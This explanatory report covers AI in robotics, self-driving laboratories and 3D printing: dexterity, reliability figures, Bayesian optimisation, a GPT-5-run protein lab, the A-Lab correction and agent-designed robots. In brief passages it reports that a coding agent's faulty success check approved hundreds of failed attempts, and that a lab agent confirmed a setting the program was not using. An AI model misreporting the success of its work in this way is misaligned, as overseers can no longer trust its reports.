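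Generalist collects most of its data without robots. People wear pincers on their hands that record what they see and how they move while they do ordinary work in homes, warehouses and factories. The company has gathered more than half a million hours this way. That is about as much time as four people spend awake by the age of twenty, and any one of them can do far more with their hands than GEN-1 can. So a shortage of hours can't be the whole problem. Today's networks probably learn less from each hour than people do, and the recordings may leave out things a child notices, such as the feel of a shoelace.

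Variety in the training data also matters. When Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 without the most varied fifth of their robot data, it did much worse on unfamiliar tasks than when they left out a random fifth. Varied data is expensive to collect because someone has to go to many places and do many different things.

Still, more general training seems to reduce how much data each new task needs. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a robot that tries a task immediately after a single demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, is put into its model's short-term memory. Across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or a zip, it succeeded 59% of the time. Ten training steps on five minutes of recordings raised that to 83%, whereas earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps. A robot that fails at such tasks one time in six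 isn't reliable enough for a factory, but it could be useful if it improved from there over an afternoon.

Simulators could give robots almost unlimited practice, but that practice often doesn't carry over to real objects. Some agents, for example, could push a block into place in simulation but failed on a real table, where friction varied. Generalist has partly solved this problem. It gave GEN-1.5 a demonstration recorded in a simulator, and a real robot then performed the task, although the model's training had included no simulated data. The demonstration only had to show what to do, because the model had already learned from real recordings how objects behave. So far this works for some short, simple tasks.

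### Touch and hands

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that developers are collecting the wrong data. His companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robot Baxter. He points out that speech and image recognition both drew on decades of work on recording sound and pictures and playing them back to people. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip, and a video of a hand captures none of what they register.

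Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

Google DeepMind's results from July 2026 are consistent with this. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the success rates from the company's charts. With a two-fingered gripper, the model succeeded in 74% of general pick-and-place attempts and 90% of precise insertions. With a five-fingered hand, it succeeded in 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag and 40% of attempts at a task with a ziplock bag. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Removing a bulb mostly takes grip and rotation, but putting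 one in also requires lining up the threads, which people do largely by feel. The gripper and the hand were tested on different tasks, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the hand itself.

Brooks also says that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Most robots in factories and warehouses still use suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s.

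### Speed, batteries and safety

In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) acknowledges that DeepMind's robots still need to move faster. Running the motors faster is not enough, because at higher speeds friction changes, camera images blur, and the model has less time to correct an error.

A slow robot can be worth buying. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. If it worked at half a person's speed and spent a third of its time charging, it would take about 18 weeks, which most factory owners would consider a bargain. Swappable batteries would shorten that. Low speed rules out a robot only where something else sets the pace, such as a conveyor or a hot pan.

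A lack of safety is harder to compensate for. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. These robots keep their balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and in a fall the legs can swing hard enough to injure someone. Full-size robots are more dangerous than small humanoids because doubling a robot's height multiplies both its mass and the energy it puts into its movements by about eight.

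Parada reports that DeepMind's system can stop a robot when somebody comes too close. That works well for a robot on wheels, but a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power. A commenter on Brooks's essay, who appears to work for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, wrote that industrial safety standards still had to expand to cover humanoids, and that separating them from people was the accepted solution in the meantime. Factories can do that, but it isn't possible for jobs that involve physical contact, such as helping an old person out of bed.

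### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose a job has 100 steps, the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single failure spoils the job. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%. To finish 99% of jobs, the robot needs 99.99% per step, so it can fail at only one step in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred.

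Robots that repair their own mistakes can finish more jobs. If the robot in this example noticed and fixed nine out of ten failures, only one failure per thousand steps would go uncorrected, and the robot would finish 90% of the jobs. GEN-1 sometimes does this. When it had a loose hold on a washer, it put the washer down and picked it up again, or used its other hand.

Generalist also reports that the model packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human intervention. If it succeeded 99% of the time and couldn't recover from errors, the odds of such a streak would be about one in 70 million, so either the model is far more reliable than that at packing blocks or it fixed its own errors. Its other streaks were shorter, such as one of 86 T-shirts.

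### Six days in a tablet factory

From 23 to 28 June 2026, the robot maker AGIBOT tested the reliability of its G2 robots, humanoids on wheels, on a working production line in China. Eight of them worked in the quality-inspection section of Longcheer Technology's tablet plant in Nanchang, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). They loaded, unloaded and moved tablets with an accuracy of one millimetre, and separated those that passed inspection from those that failed. AGIBOT had announced the dates in advance and streamed the work publicly, so it couldn't publish only the best day's results.

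AGIBOT (2026) reports that its robots performed 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, which implies about six failures. The company did the counting itself and named no outside observer. It also didn't define a failure or disclose how often people stepped in.

Even the length of the trial is unclear. China Daily describes six days of continuous work, which would be 144 hours, but a later release from AGIBOT gives about 100 cumulative hours. The 64-hour figure is plausible if it refers to the line's running time, because each of the eight robots would then have done a task every 28 seconds. Particle.news' *AGIBOT Sets 2026 ‘Deployment Year One’ After Robots Go Live* reports a company figure of 19 to 20 seconds per cycle for the same line.

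If the count is right, the robots were as reliable as they would need to be on each step of a 100-step job, though they were doing a few repeated tasks at prepared workstations. AGIBOT's executives told China Daily that the first workstation took about four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks. The company published no comparison with a human worker or with an ordinary loading machine, which could probably do much of the same work. One of the executives said the main constraint on wider use is finding jobs where the robots make commercial sense, rather than manufacturing enough of them.

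### Would general AI solve robotics?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because teleoperation shows that machines under competent control can do skilled work. Such an AI could operate robots almost by definition, since teleoperating a robot is a remote job. The disagreement is about how much manual work even an excellent operator could do with existing robots, and whether an AI could learn to operate them that well.

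Binder has good evidence that skilled work doesn't always require a humanlike hand. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and no sense of touch. Robots also don't have to hold tools made for people, because a factory can mount the tool directly on the arm.

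The prosthesis example is weaker than it looks, because the wearer can still feel forces through the rest of the arm and may have another hand. The film with the matches supports both positions. Numb fingertips made the woman much slower, but she did light the match, and she had had no time to practise without touch. One reader reminded Brooks of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He added that people constantly reach into places they can't see, such as the inside pocket of a bag, and recognise objects there by feel. A robot without a sense of touch can't do this, even with better control.

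The shirt-folding study directly tested how well robot arms perform under skilled human control. Ten expert operators failed almost one time in five, so today's arms and remote controls limit even skilled people. The operators were new to those arms, however, and would presumably have improved with practice. A more useful experiment would let expert teleoperators practise a range of ordinary manual jobs for several weeks and then compare their output with that of workers doing the same jobs in person. This would give a rough estimate of what today's hardware could do with a much better AI in control.

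Recent results count against the most pessimistic reading of Brooks on whether AI can learn manual skill. He predicted in 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Within a year, GEN-1 was packing phones into cases in 15.5 seconds, and AGIBOT's robots were working on a commercial line. Neither result refutes him, because GEN-1 learned from pincers that record more than video, AGIBOT hasn't shown that its robots make a profit, and Brooks had already accepted that robots can fold towels without a sense of touch. He also expected companies to replace humanoids' legs with wheels and still call them humanoids, as AGIBOT has done. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

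General AI models with no special training in robotics are the most direct test of Binder's claim. In the SEAR experiments, GPT-6 Astra usually succeeded on real robots when it chose commands as it went along, but this was slow. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to handle delays of up to about a quarter of a second. Binder assumes that an AI able to do all remote work would have mastered real-time control, but most remote work, with exceptions such as flying drones, can be done with pauses of several seconds.

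An AI that can't react quickly could still train a small, fast network that can, as robotics researchers already do. DeepMind, for example, uses one model to plan and another to move the robot. So general AI would probably make existing robots much more useful, especially in factories that can rearrange their work around grippers and cameras. It would help less where people work by feel. To install the wiring behind a car's dashboard, a robot might need touch sensors that nobody has built yet or a redesigned dashboard.

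## How do automated laboratories work, and how much do they speed up research?

Automated laboratories speed up research because machines can run more experiments in a day than people can, and because software can reach a good result with fewer experiments. The gain can be very large when a test takes a minute and produces one clear number. It is smaller and less certain over a whole research project, because that also includes slow tests, manual preparation and checking that the machine's findings are real.

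In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. These laboratories avoid most of the difficulty robots have with manual work by standardizing the tasks. At the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston, each instrument sits on a cart with its own robot arm, and a track carries samples from cart to cart. The samples travel in plastic plates of a standard size, so the arms only have to repeat a few motions. Laboratories of this kind don't need general-purpose robots, though such robots might one day staff ordinary laboratories.

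### One turn of the loop

Physicists at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico wanted to steer the kind of light that LEDs give off, which normally spreads in all directions. They could do this by projecting a laser pattern onto a light-emitting chip, because the pattern changes how different parts of the chip's surface bend light. Some patterns worked much better than others, and no theory could predict the best ones.

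The loop starts with a goal that a machine can score, in this case the share of the light that goes in a chosen direction. The software picks a pattern, a projector puts it on the chip, and a detector measures the light ten times to see how much the reading varies. The software adds the result to its data, revises its predictions for other patterns, and picks again. Each pattern is a curve of 3,840 values, which is far too many to search directly. In *Self-driving lab discovers principles for steering spontaneous emission*, Desai, Addamane and colleagues (2024) first trained a neural network to generate such curves from four numbers, so the software only had to search for good values of those four.

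Within about 300 experiments, the share of the chip's light going in the chosen direction increased by a factor of 2.2 on average across the angles tested, and by a factor of 3.77 at the best angle. Sandia National Laboratories' *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control* reports that the experiments took about five hours, or one a minute. The best patterns combined the shapes of a lens and a grating, whereas the physicists had used only gratings. Another network fitted an equation to the results so that people could check why the patterns worked.

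The physicists compared these patterns with their own earlier ones. The five hours don't include the time it took to build the chip and automate the equipment. The problem also suits automation unusually well, because changing the experiment means changing a picture, with nothing to mix, heat or clean.

### How the software chooses

Most self-driving laboratories choose experiments using Bayesian optimisation. In this method, a statistical model predicts the result of each experiment the laboratory could run next and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so its predictions are more certain for recipes close to those already tested.

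Suppose a laboratory wants the highest yield from a chemical reaction. Its best recipe so far yields 50 grams, and the model makes these predictions for three untested recipes:

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Chance of beating 50 g | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 g | 1 g | 98% | 2.0 g |
| B | 48 g | 8 g | 40% | 2.3 g |
| C | 40 g | 5 g | 2% | 0.04 g |

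Expected improvement is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the record, counting any result below the record as zero. By this measure, the laboratory should test recipe B next. Recipe A will almost certainly beat the record, but probably by only about 2 grams. Recipe B will more likely than not fall short, but it will reach 56 grams if its yield is one standard deviation above the prediction. Another common rule adds twice the uncertainty to the prediction. B also scores highest by that rule, with 64 against 54 for A and 50 for C.

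Even if B then yields only 44 grams, the test is useful because the model's predictions for similar recipes become lower and more certain. The laboratory will probably test A next. If it always tested the recipe with the highest predicted yield, it could spend all its time on small variations of A and never learn whether a very different recipe works better.

A person has to decide beforehand which ingredients and settings the software may vary. For example, Bayesian optimisation can find the best amount of salt, but it can't try sugar unless someone has included it as an option.

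### What language models add

A language model can suggest the sugar because it has learned from the scientific literature. It can also take instructions in ordinary language and write the code that connects instruments to one another. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025) describes agents that store a scientist's explanation of a procedure and look it up in later sessions.

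OpenAI and Ginkgo used a language model to look for the cheapest way to make a fluorescent test protein by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports six rounds of experiments and more than 36,000 mixtures. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the six rounds included 29,527 mixtures and the whole project included 36,000.

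Each plate had 384 small wells. OpenAI's model GPT-5 specified 78 mixtures for a plate, with four copies of each to show how much results varied by chance. A checking program rejected plans the machines could not carry out. The machines dispensed the liquids, kept most plates at 30°C for about 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them, and designed the next plates.

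The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 new ingredients, and several ended up in the top recipes. Some of its proposals matched ingredients that had been important to the earlier record, although it had not yet seen the paper describing it.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, people gave it web access, data-analysis tools and the paper on the earlier record, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Results jumped in that round, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. A litre of the winning mixture cost about 23% less than a litre of the old one and made 27% more protein. Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, and the laboratory's protocol fixed the amounts of both for every mixture. GPT-5's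 choices among the cheaper chemicals lowered the cost a little and probably account for a good part of the extra protein. Smith and colleagues did not test Bayesian optimisation on the same problem with the same budget, so the result doesn't show that a language model searches better.

People also prepared and loaded the chemicals and wrote the machines' protocols. They tested the top recipes by hand in larger tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. The winning recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in a small well, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. When the team tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, six appeared clearly on a standard laboratory test.

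Language models may save more time in preparing experiments than in choosing them. Scientists compete for time at synchrotrons, ring-shaped accelerators that produce intense X-rays, and spend much of it aligning the sample. Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026) describes an agent called the AI X-ray scientist, built on an off-the-shelf language model, that can align a crystal by itself. In a test at the SLAC laboratory in California, it sent commands to the instrument, read the X-ray patterns and worked out the crystal's orientation. When a motor caused an unexpected problem, the agent worked around it and used what it had learned in later steps. Northeastern doesn't report how long a person would have taken. *AutoXRD* (2026) classifies the agent as an alignment tool, which is a narrower role than its name implies.

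An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory gives better evidence of how much time automation saves. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist directed a team of coding agents for more than 50 hours over three sessions to map how tiny rods pack together in a film. Setup took about two hours, whereas a basic automated experiment had previously taken roughly six and usually needed three experts. When the scientist asked for a change, such as a new goal for the search, the first measurement from the modified experiment typically came 22 minutes later, compared with a few hours in the past. The older times are the researchers' rough figures and don't come from a controlled comparison, but the difference is large enough that it is probably real.

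Bayesian optimisation still chose where to measure, using a Gaussian process, and the agents wrote and adjusted the programs around it. The scientist also caught mistakes that the agents had missed. One agent confirmed that the smallest distance between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres, but the program was not using that setting, and the scientist saw on the map that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres.

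### The A-Lab dispute

A misread result can do more damage than a wrong setting, because the loop bases its next experiments on that result. A dispute over the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, was about whether results had been misread.

Computers can predict stable compounds much faster than chemists can make them. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, told Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* that making one may take two weeks, or six months of work may lead nowhere. In the A-Lab, robots mixed and heated powders and took an X-ray pattern of the product. Software compared this with the pattern expected for the predicted compound, and could choose another recipe if they didn't match. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November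 2023) introduced the laboratory. Its original abstract, which the literature index QxMD still carries, claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Compounds with different arrangements of atoms can produce very similar X-ray patterns. The critics said that in many cases the software had reported a new compound with its metal atoms in a regular order, when the robots had probably made a known compound with the same atoms mixed at random. Ceder's group defended the syntheses but accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully.

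In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later acknowledged the concerns about identification and novelty. A manual re-analysis upheld 36 of the 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive, according to *Author correction*, Briefly's summary of the notice. The team also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper's title no longer includes the word.

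If the re-analysis is right, the robots made the intended materials about 60% of the time, which is still impressive for 17 days. But the study is poor evidence that a self-driving laboratory can discover materials. The error resembles one from robotics, where a coding agent's faulty success check approved hundreds of failed attempts. Both systems could repeat their work quickly but could not reliably check whether it had succeeded.

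Researchers have since worked on this weakness. In 2026, Ceder and others published Dara, a program that considers several possible identifications for each X-ray pattern. *AutoXRD* tests agents on eleven families of analysis tasks using measured patterns. Similar agents had each been tested on one to eight cases.

### What the sixfold figure measures

The often-quoted claim that self-driving laboratories speed up research sixfold comes from *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of published comparisons. The reported acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. This factor is the number of experiments that a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number that the tested software needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments and Bayesian optimisation takes 10, the factor is 6.

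The figure is based on the number of experiments and doesn't directly measure how many days they took. The comparison was usually with choosing experiments at random, which a competent chemist would rarely do. Only seven of the 33 factors in the review came from physical experiments done for the comparison, and the rest came from replaying old data or from computer models. Laboratories are probably also more willing to publish a comparison that makes their software look good.

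Comparisons with people are scarcer. In one simulated problem with a single temperature to adjust, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed 10, so the experts needed about 1.3 times as many. Another study compared the software with 50 expert chemists, using existing data on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software was ahead on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists did. People can draw on their knowledge of chemistry at the start, but they find it hard to keep track of ten interacting variables. A language model might supply the early knowledge, and Bayesian optimisation could then do the later search.

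### How experiments limit the speed of research

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 30 go on thinking and 70 on experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still leave 70 days of experiments, so the project would go only 1.4 times faster. Speeding up the experiments as well makes a much larger difference:

| | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
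| Today | 30 days | 70 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 70 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Experiments six times faster | 30 | 11.7 | 41.7 | 2.4 |
| Both | 0 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 8.6 |

The speedup of 8.6 falls if any part of the experimental work stays slow. If 10 of the 70 days go on preparation that nobody can speed up, the other 60 shrink to 10, the project takes 20 days, and the speedup is 5. If software reduces the number of experiments only by a factor of 1.3, as it did against the human experts when there was one temperature to adjust, the project takes about 54 days even with instant thinking, and the speedup is less than 2.

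The OpenAI and Ginkgo project shows how large the remaining work can be. The project took six months, but its six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation if all the plates in each round had incubated together for 20 hours. During those six months, people obtained new ingredients, fixed problems with the liquids, improved the cell extract and shared the machines with other users. A faster model would have removed little of that delay. Money matters too. Smith and colleagues report that chemicals and disposable supplies, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in such a laboratory.

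Untested ideas may therefore pile up as AI produces more of them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science, and ranks testing a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders. This is a judgement rather than a measurement of how long projects take, but the calculation also suggests that testing would become a bottleneck when thinking gets faster and experiments don't.

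Instant thinking might speed up research more than 1.4 times, however, because better thinking can also make some experiments unnecessary. In one case that Adesiji and colleagues collected, researchers searching for tough structures first gave their software information from engineering simulations. The software then needed a tenth as many physical tests as the same method without that information. If AI can predict most results reliably, the 70 days will shrink even if no machine runs faster. The saving will be smallest in fields where simulations are poor, which tend to be the fields that need the most experiments.

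*Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* describes the Genesis Mission, a US government programme launched in November 2025 to link supercomputers, data and experimental facilities. The programme aims to double the productivity of research and development within a decade, a more modest goal than the sixfold figure.

### Which experiments resist automation

Some experiments are slow because the process they measure is slow. If a battery takes two hours to charge and discharge, testing it for a thousand cycles takes 83 days, whether a person or a robot runs the test. In such cases, running fewer experiments can even take longer. A laboratory that tests 50 randomly chosen batteries at once finishes in 83 days. If software needs only ten tests but waits for each result before choosing the next, the project takes more than two years. The acceleration factor would be 5, because the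 software needed a fifth as many tests, although the project took ten times as long. In practice, a laboratory would test batteries in batches and try to predict their life from the first weeks of data, so the delay need not be so long.

Other experiments depend on a machine that few people can use. Luthra and colleagues point out that many agents can divide up a computing job, but physical experiments often have to share one instrument and one sample. The sample may also change during the measurement, so nobody can go back and try a different choice.

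Materials can also be hard to handle. In the first round at Ginkgo, identical mixtures often gave results that differed by more than 40%. Staff had to replace one ingredient with another that stayed dissolved, and dilute others so that the machines could dispense them accurately. Powders that clump and pastes that stick cause similar problems. If researchers will run an experiment only once or twice, working out how to automate the handling can take longer than doing the experiment by hand.

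Robots need better batteries, magnets, motors and gears, and self-driving laboratories would probably help with some more than others. Battery electrolytes are a promising case because machines handle liquids well and can quickly measure how easily a liquid conducts ions. In one case reviewed by Adesiji and colleagues, software found a highly conductive electrolyte with one sixth as many experiments as random search. For battery life, two comparisons on recorded data found that software reduced the number of experiments by factors of 2 and 5, but each test is slow.

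A motor with stronger magnets can turn a joint with more force for the same weight, and magnets that needed fewer rare-earth metals could be easier to obtain. Magnets are harder to develop in an automated laboratory, because every candidate has to go through a furnace, often as a powder, and its strength depends on the arrangement of tiny crystals as well as on the ingredients. Software could still vary both the alloy and its heat treatment, and measuring a finished magnet is quick. For gears, the slow part is the wear test, since a gearbox that runs smoothly for a day may still fail after a year.

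A motor's performance depends on its shape, windings and cooling as much as on any one material. AI could compare thousands of designs in simulation, so a laboratory would only have to build and test the best few. Factories also have to be able to make the new material in bulk. The Ginkgo recipe's yield changed tenfold between a tube and a small well, and a magnet alloy that can be made by the gram may need much more development before it can be made by the tonne.

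## How could AI improve 3D printing, and how many of its own parts can a machine make?

AI can help engineers design parts for 3D printing, find settings that work for difficult metals, and correct some flaws while the printer is running. Even with these improvements, moulding is still far cheaper for large numbers of parts. A 3D printer can make some of its own parts. RepRap, the best-known attempt at this, makes 48% of them, or 13% if the count includes nuts, bolts and washers. It can't make its own motors or chips.

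### Plastic, resin and metal powder

3D printing, which the industry calls additive manufacturing, starts with a digital model of the part. Software cuts the model into thin horizontal slices, and the printer builds them one on top of another.

Filament printers melt a plastic thread and squeeze it through a moving nozzle. They are the cheapest kind, but their parts tend to break between layers. Resin printers shine ultraviolet light on a liquid that hardens where the light hits it, which gives finer detail but often a more brittle part. Metal powder printers spread a layer of powder about as thin as a hair, melt it with a laser where the part should be solid, and repeat. Their parts can be strong enough for aircraft but usually need heat treatment and machining, and the machines are expensive.

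None of these printers needs a tool made for a particular part. A bracket with internal channels costs about as much to print as a plain one that uses the same amount of material, and changing the design requires only a new file. But printing more copies doesn't reduce the time each one takes.

Moulding costs more than printing up front but less per part. Suppose, for illustration, that a steel mould costs $20,000 and each moulded bracket then costs $0.50, while a printed bracket costs $10.50. Moulding saves $10 a bracket, so the mould pays for itself after 2,000 brackets.

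| Brackets made | Cost of each if moulded | Cost of each if printed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200.50 | $10.50 |
| 2,000 | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| 100,000 | $0.70 | $10.50 |

Stamping metal sheet works in the same way, with a costly pair of steel dies and a press that makes a part in seconds.

AI could move the break-even point in either direction. If it halved the cost of printing, the mould would pay for itself only after about 4,200 brackets. If it halved the cost of the mould instead, 1,000 would be enough. Doing both would leave the break-even point almost unchanged, at about 2,100. So better AI doesn't necessarily favour printing, and a company making a million robots would probably still mould, cast or stamp most of their parts.

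### From requirements to a shape

An engineer designing a bracket starts with the forces on it, the points where it is fixed and the space available. *Physics-in-the-Loop*, a paper from May 2026, gives an AI system this information and has it produce a computer model of an aluminium part. The part should carry two to five times the expected load while using as little metal as possible. Finite element analysis checks the design by dividing the shape into many small pieces and calculating the stress in each.

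Such checks matter because a part can look right and still break. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) criticises earlier tests for comparing the AI's part with a single reference shape, even though many shapes could do the same job.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) reports results for parts with more than a thousand adjustable dimensions. In one example, an agent reduced the quantity it was minimising by 32.2% in simulation. Its first three redesigns broke the design limits because one had too small an inner diameter and two were too short. Each time, it compared its predictions with the simulated results before trying again. The final design's inner diameter was 21.2521 mm, only 0.003 mm above the minimum. A real part could easily vary by more than that, so an engineer would probably want a larger margin.

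A part also has to suit the printer. A horizontal round hole has a nearly flat roof, which sags because nothing supports the plastic from below. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), an open library of instructions for AI agents, includes a routine that turns the part to a better angle and changes such holes into teardrops, whose sloping roofs support themselves. *AgentsCAD* (2026) has two agents take turns revising a part until it suits a filament printer, and then tests the result by printing it.

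### Catching flaws before and during a print

Plastic shrinks as it cools, which can make the corners of a part curl upwards. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, found that an 80 mm part curled away from its base when they printed it in ABS, a common plastic. Commercial printers prevented this by keeping the whole part at about 70°C. The RepRap team switched to a plant-based plastic that hardly curled.

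Software that predicted warping could recommend changes to prevent it before anyone wasted a day of printing. *LLM-ADAM* (2026) uses AI agents to look for anomalies before a print starts, such as errors in the printer's instructions, which are easy to fix at that stage.

Other flaws appear only once the printer is running. *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026) describes an early system, LLM-3D Print, that photographs each layer from above. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o check the photos for defects and change the settings for the next layers. A language model is fast enough for this because it only has to respond between layers.

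A printer needs a faster controller to correct a line of plastic as it leaves the nozzle. *Closed Loop Reference Optimization for Extrusion Additive Manufacturing* (2025) describes one that predicts the line's width from the force on the plastic and immediately adjusts the flow. On a real printer, it brought the output closer to its target and shortened the response time. The method uses mathematical optimisation rather than a language model, so some of the improvement in printing will come from ordinary control engineering.

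Repairing a visible defect is harder. The robot-arm printer in *Defect Mitigation for Robot Arm-based Additive Manufacturing Utilizing Intelligent Control and IOT* (2025) finds defects with a camera and fills them in, but it works only on flat surfaces with regular defects.

### Metals that are hard to print

Every alloy needs its own combination of laser power and speed. With too little heat, the new layer doesn't fuse with the one below, while too much boils the metal and traps bubbles of gas. AI agents can rule out many bad combinations by calculation. Pak and colleagues' *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Evaluation* (2025) describes a system that calculates an alloy's properties and maps the settings likely to leave gaps. *AgentAM* (2026) is about spatter, the droplets that fly out of the molten metal and can cause flaws where they land.

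The best physical result is for GRCop-42, a copper alloy that NASA developed for aerospace. Copper reflects most infrared light and quickly carries heat away, so common infrared lasers have trouble melting it. Fadhel, Zuckschwerdt and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of Feasible 3D Printing Configurations for Metal Alloys*, had software choose which settings to test next, much as a self-driving laboratory does. They got several defect-free prints within three months, after specialists had spent several months on manual trials without success. This comparison may overstate the software's advantage, because the researchers could have learned from the failed trials.

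A defect-free sample isn't enough for an aircraft maker, which has to qualify the process by showing that the same machine, powder and settings reliably produce parts of the required strength. This takes many test pieces, including some for fatigue tests, which can bend a piece back and forth millions of times. AI could reduce the number of pieces by predicting which settings matter most, or by linking camera records of each layer to later failures. Each remaining fatigue test would take as long as before, and regulators would have to trust the predictions. So the evidence that AI can find settings faster doesn't show that it can shorten qualification by a similar amount.

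### Robots designed by AI and built by hand

Agents that design single parts might also design whole machines. Earlier tests of this, such as RLE-Bench, were mostly in simulation. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) built 135 robots that agents had designed.

Researchers at MIT tested four agents, built on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to design a small robot, and a timed sequence of motor speeds, to cross one of ten obstacles. The obstacles included a wall, a gap, a seesaw, a narrow bridge and a rope, and each had three levels of difficulty. The agent could choose from about 3,000 parts like those in toy construction sets, including motors and gears, and could run 30 simulations. If none succeeded, it got 30 more and could add up to four copies of a plastic part it designed, which the researchers would print. The researchers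 built every robot that passed in simulation and gave it up to three tries on the real obstacle.

Their first simulator, based on published data about the parts, was useless. It passed 15 robots, and none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, frames sagged and gears came apart. The researchers then had Opus 5.5 improve the simulator. It asked for simple measurements, one of which showed that a connecting pin resisted turning with less than a fifth of the assumed force, and it compared videos of the real robots with their simulated runs. The main results come from this improved simulator:

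| Difficulty | Tasks passed in simulation | Share of those robots that crossed the real course | Tasks that ended with a working robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 98% | 77% | 75% |
| Level 2 | 70% | 68% | 48% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 42% | 20% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The hardest obstacles were more difficult at both stages, so only about one task in five produced a working robot.

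The agents' engineering knowledge helped. Two conventional search methods, given the same parts and number of simulations, passed none of the 30 tasks. The agents also needed to test their designs. When a model had to produce a design in one attempt without a simulator, it passed at most two tasks.

Agents also learned from real failures. For each of the 18 failures at the two easier levels, the agent that had designed the robot received videos of the failure alongside the simulation. In one video, the spoked wheels of Opus 5.5's robot spun against a ridge that they had climbed in simulation. Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction until the virtual robot failed in the same way, then designed a different drive, which crossed the ridge. After one round of redesigns, five of the 18 still failed, and the success rate at these levels rose from 73% to 93%. However, each agent had already seen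 its robot fail on the same obstacle, so this doesn't show that its next robot would work the first time.

Combining abilities was harder. When the researchers asked each agent for one robot that could cross all ten obstacles at the easiest level, the best robot crossed six real ones. The obstacles place conflicting demands on the design, since a robot that hangs from a rope should be light, one that climbs a wall needs a long reach, and one that crosses a narrow bridge has to be slim. Dividing the work among specialist agents raised the best score to seven. Designing a useful general-purpose robot would involve many more such conflicts.

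People were the slowest part of the process. They spent an estimated 240 hours building, repairing and testing the robots, while the agents ran about 120 simulations for every robot built. The typical successful design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the design with the fewest pieces for the same task, and took about 80 minutes to assemble. Nobody had asked the agents to make assembly easy, so they could probably make it much easier.

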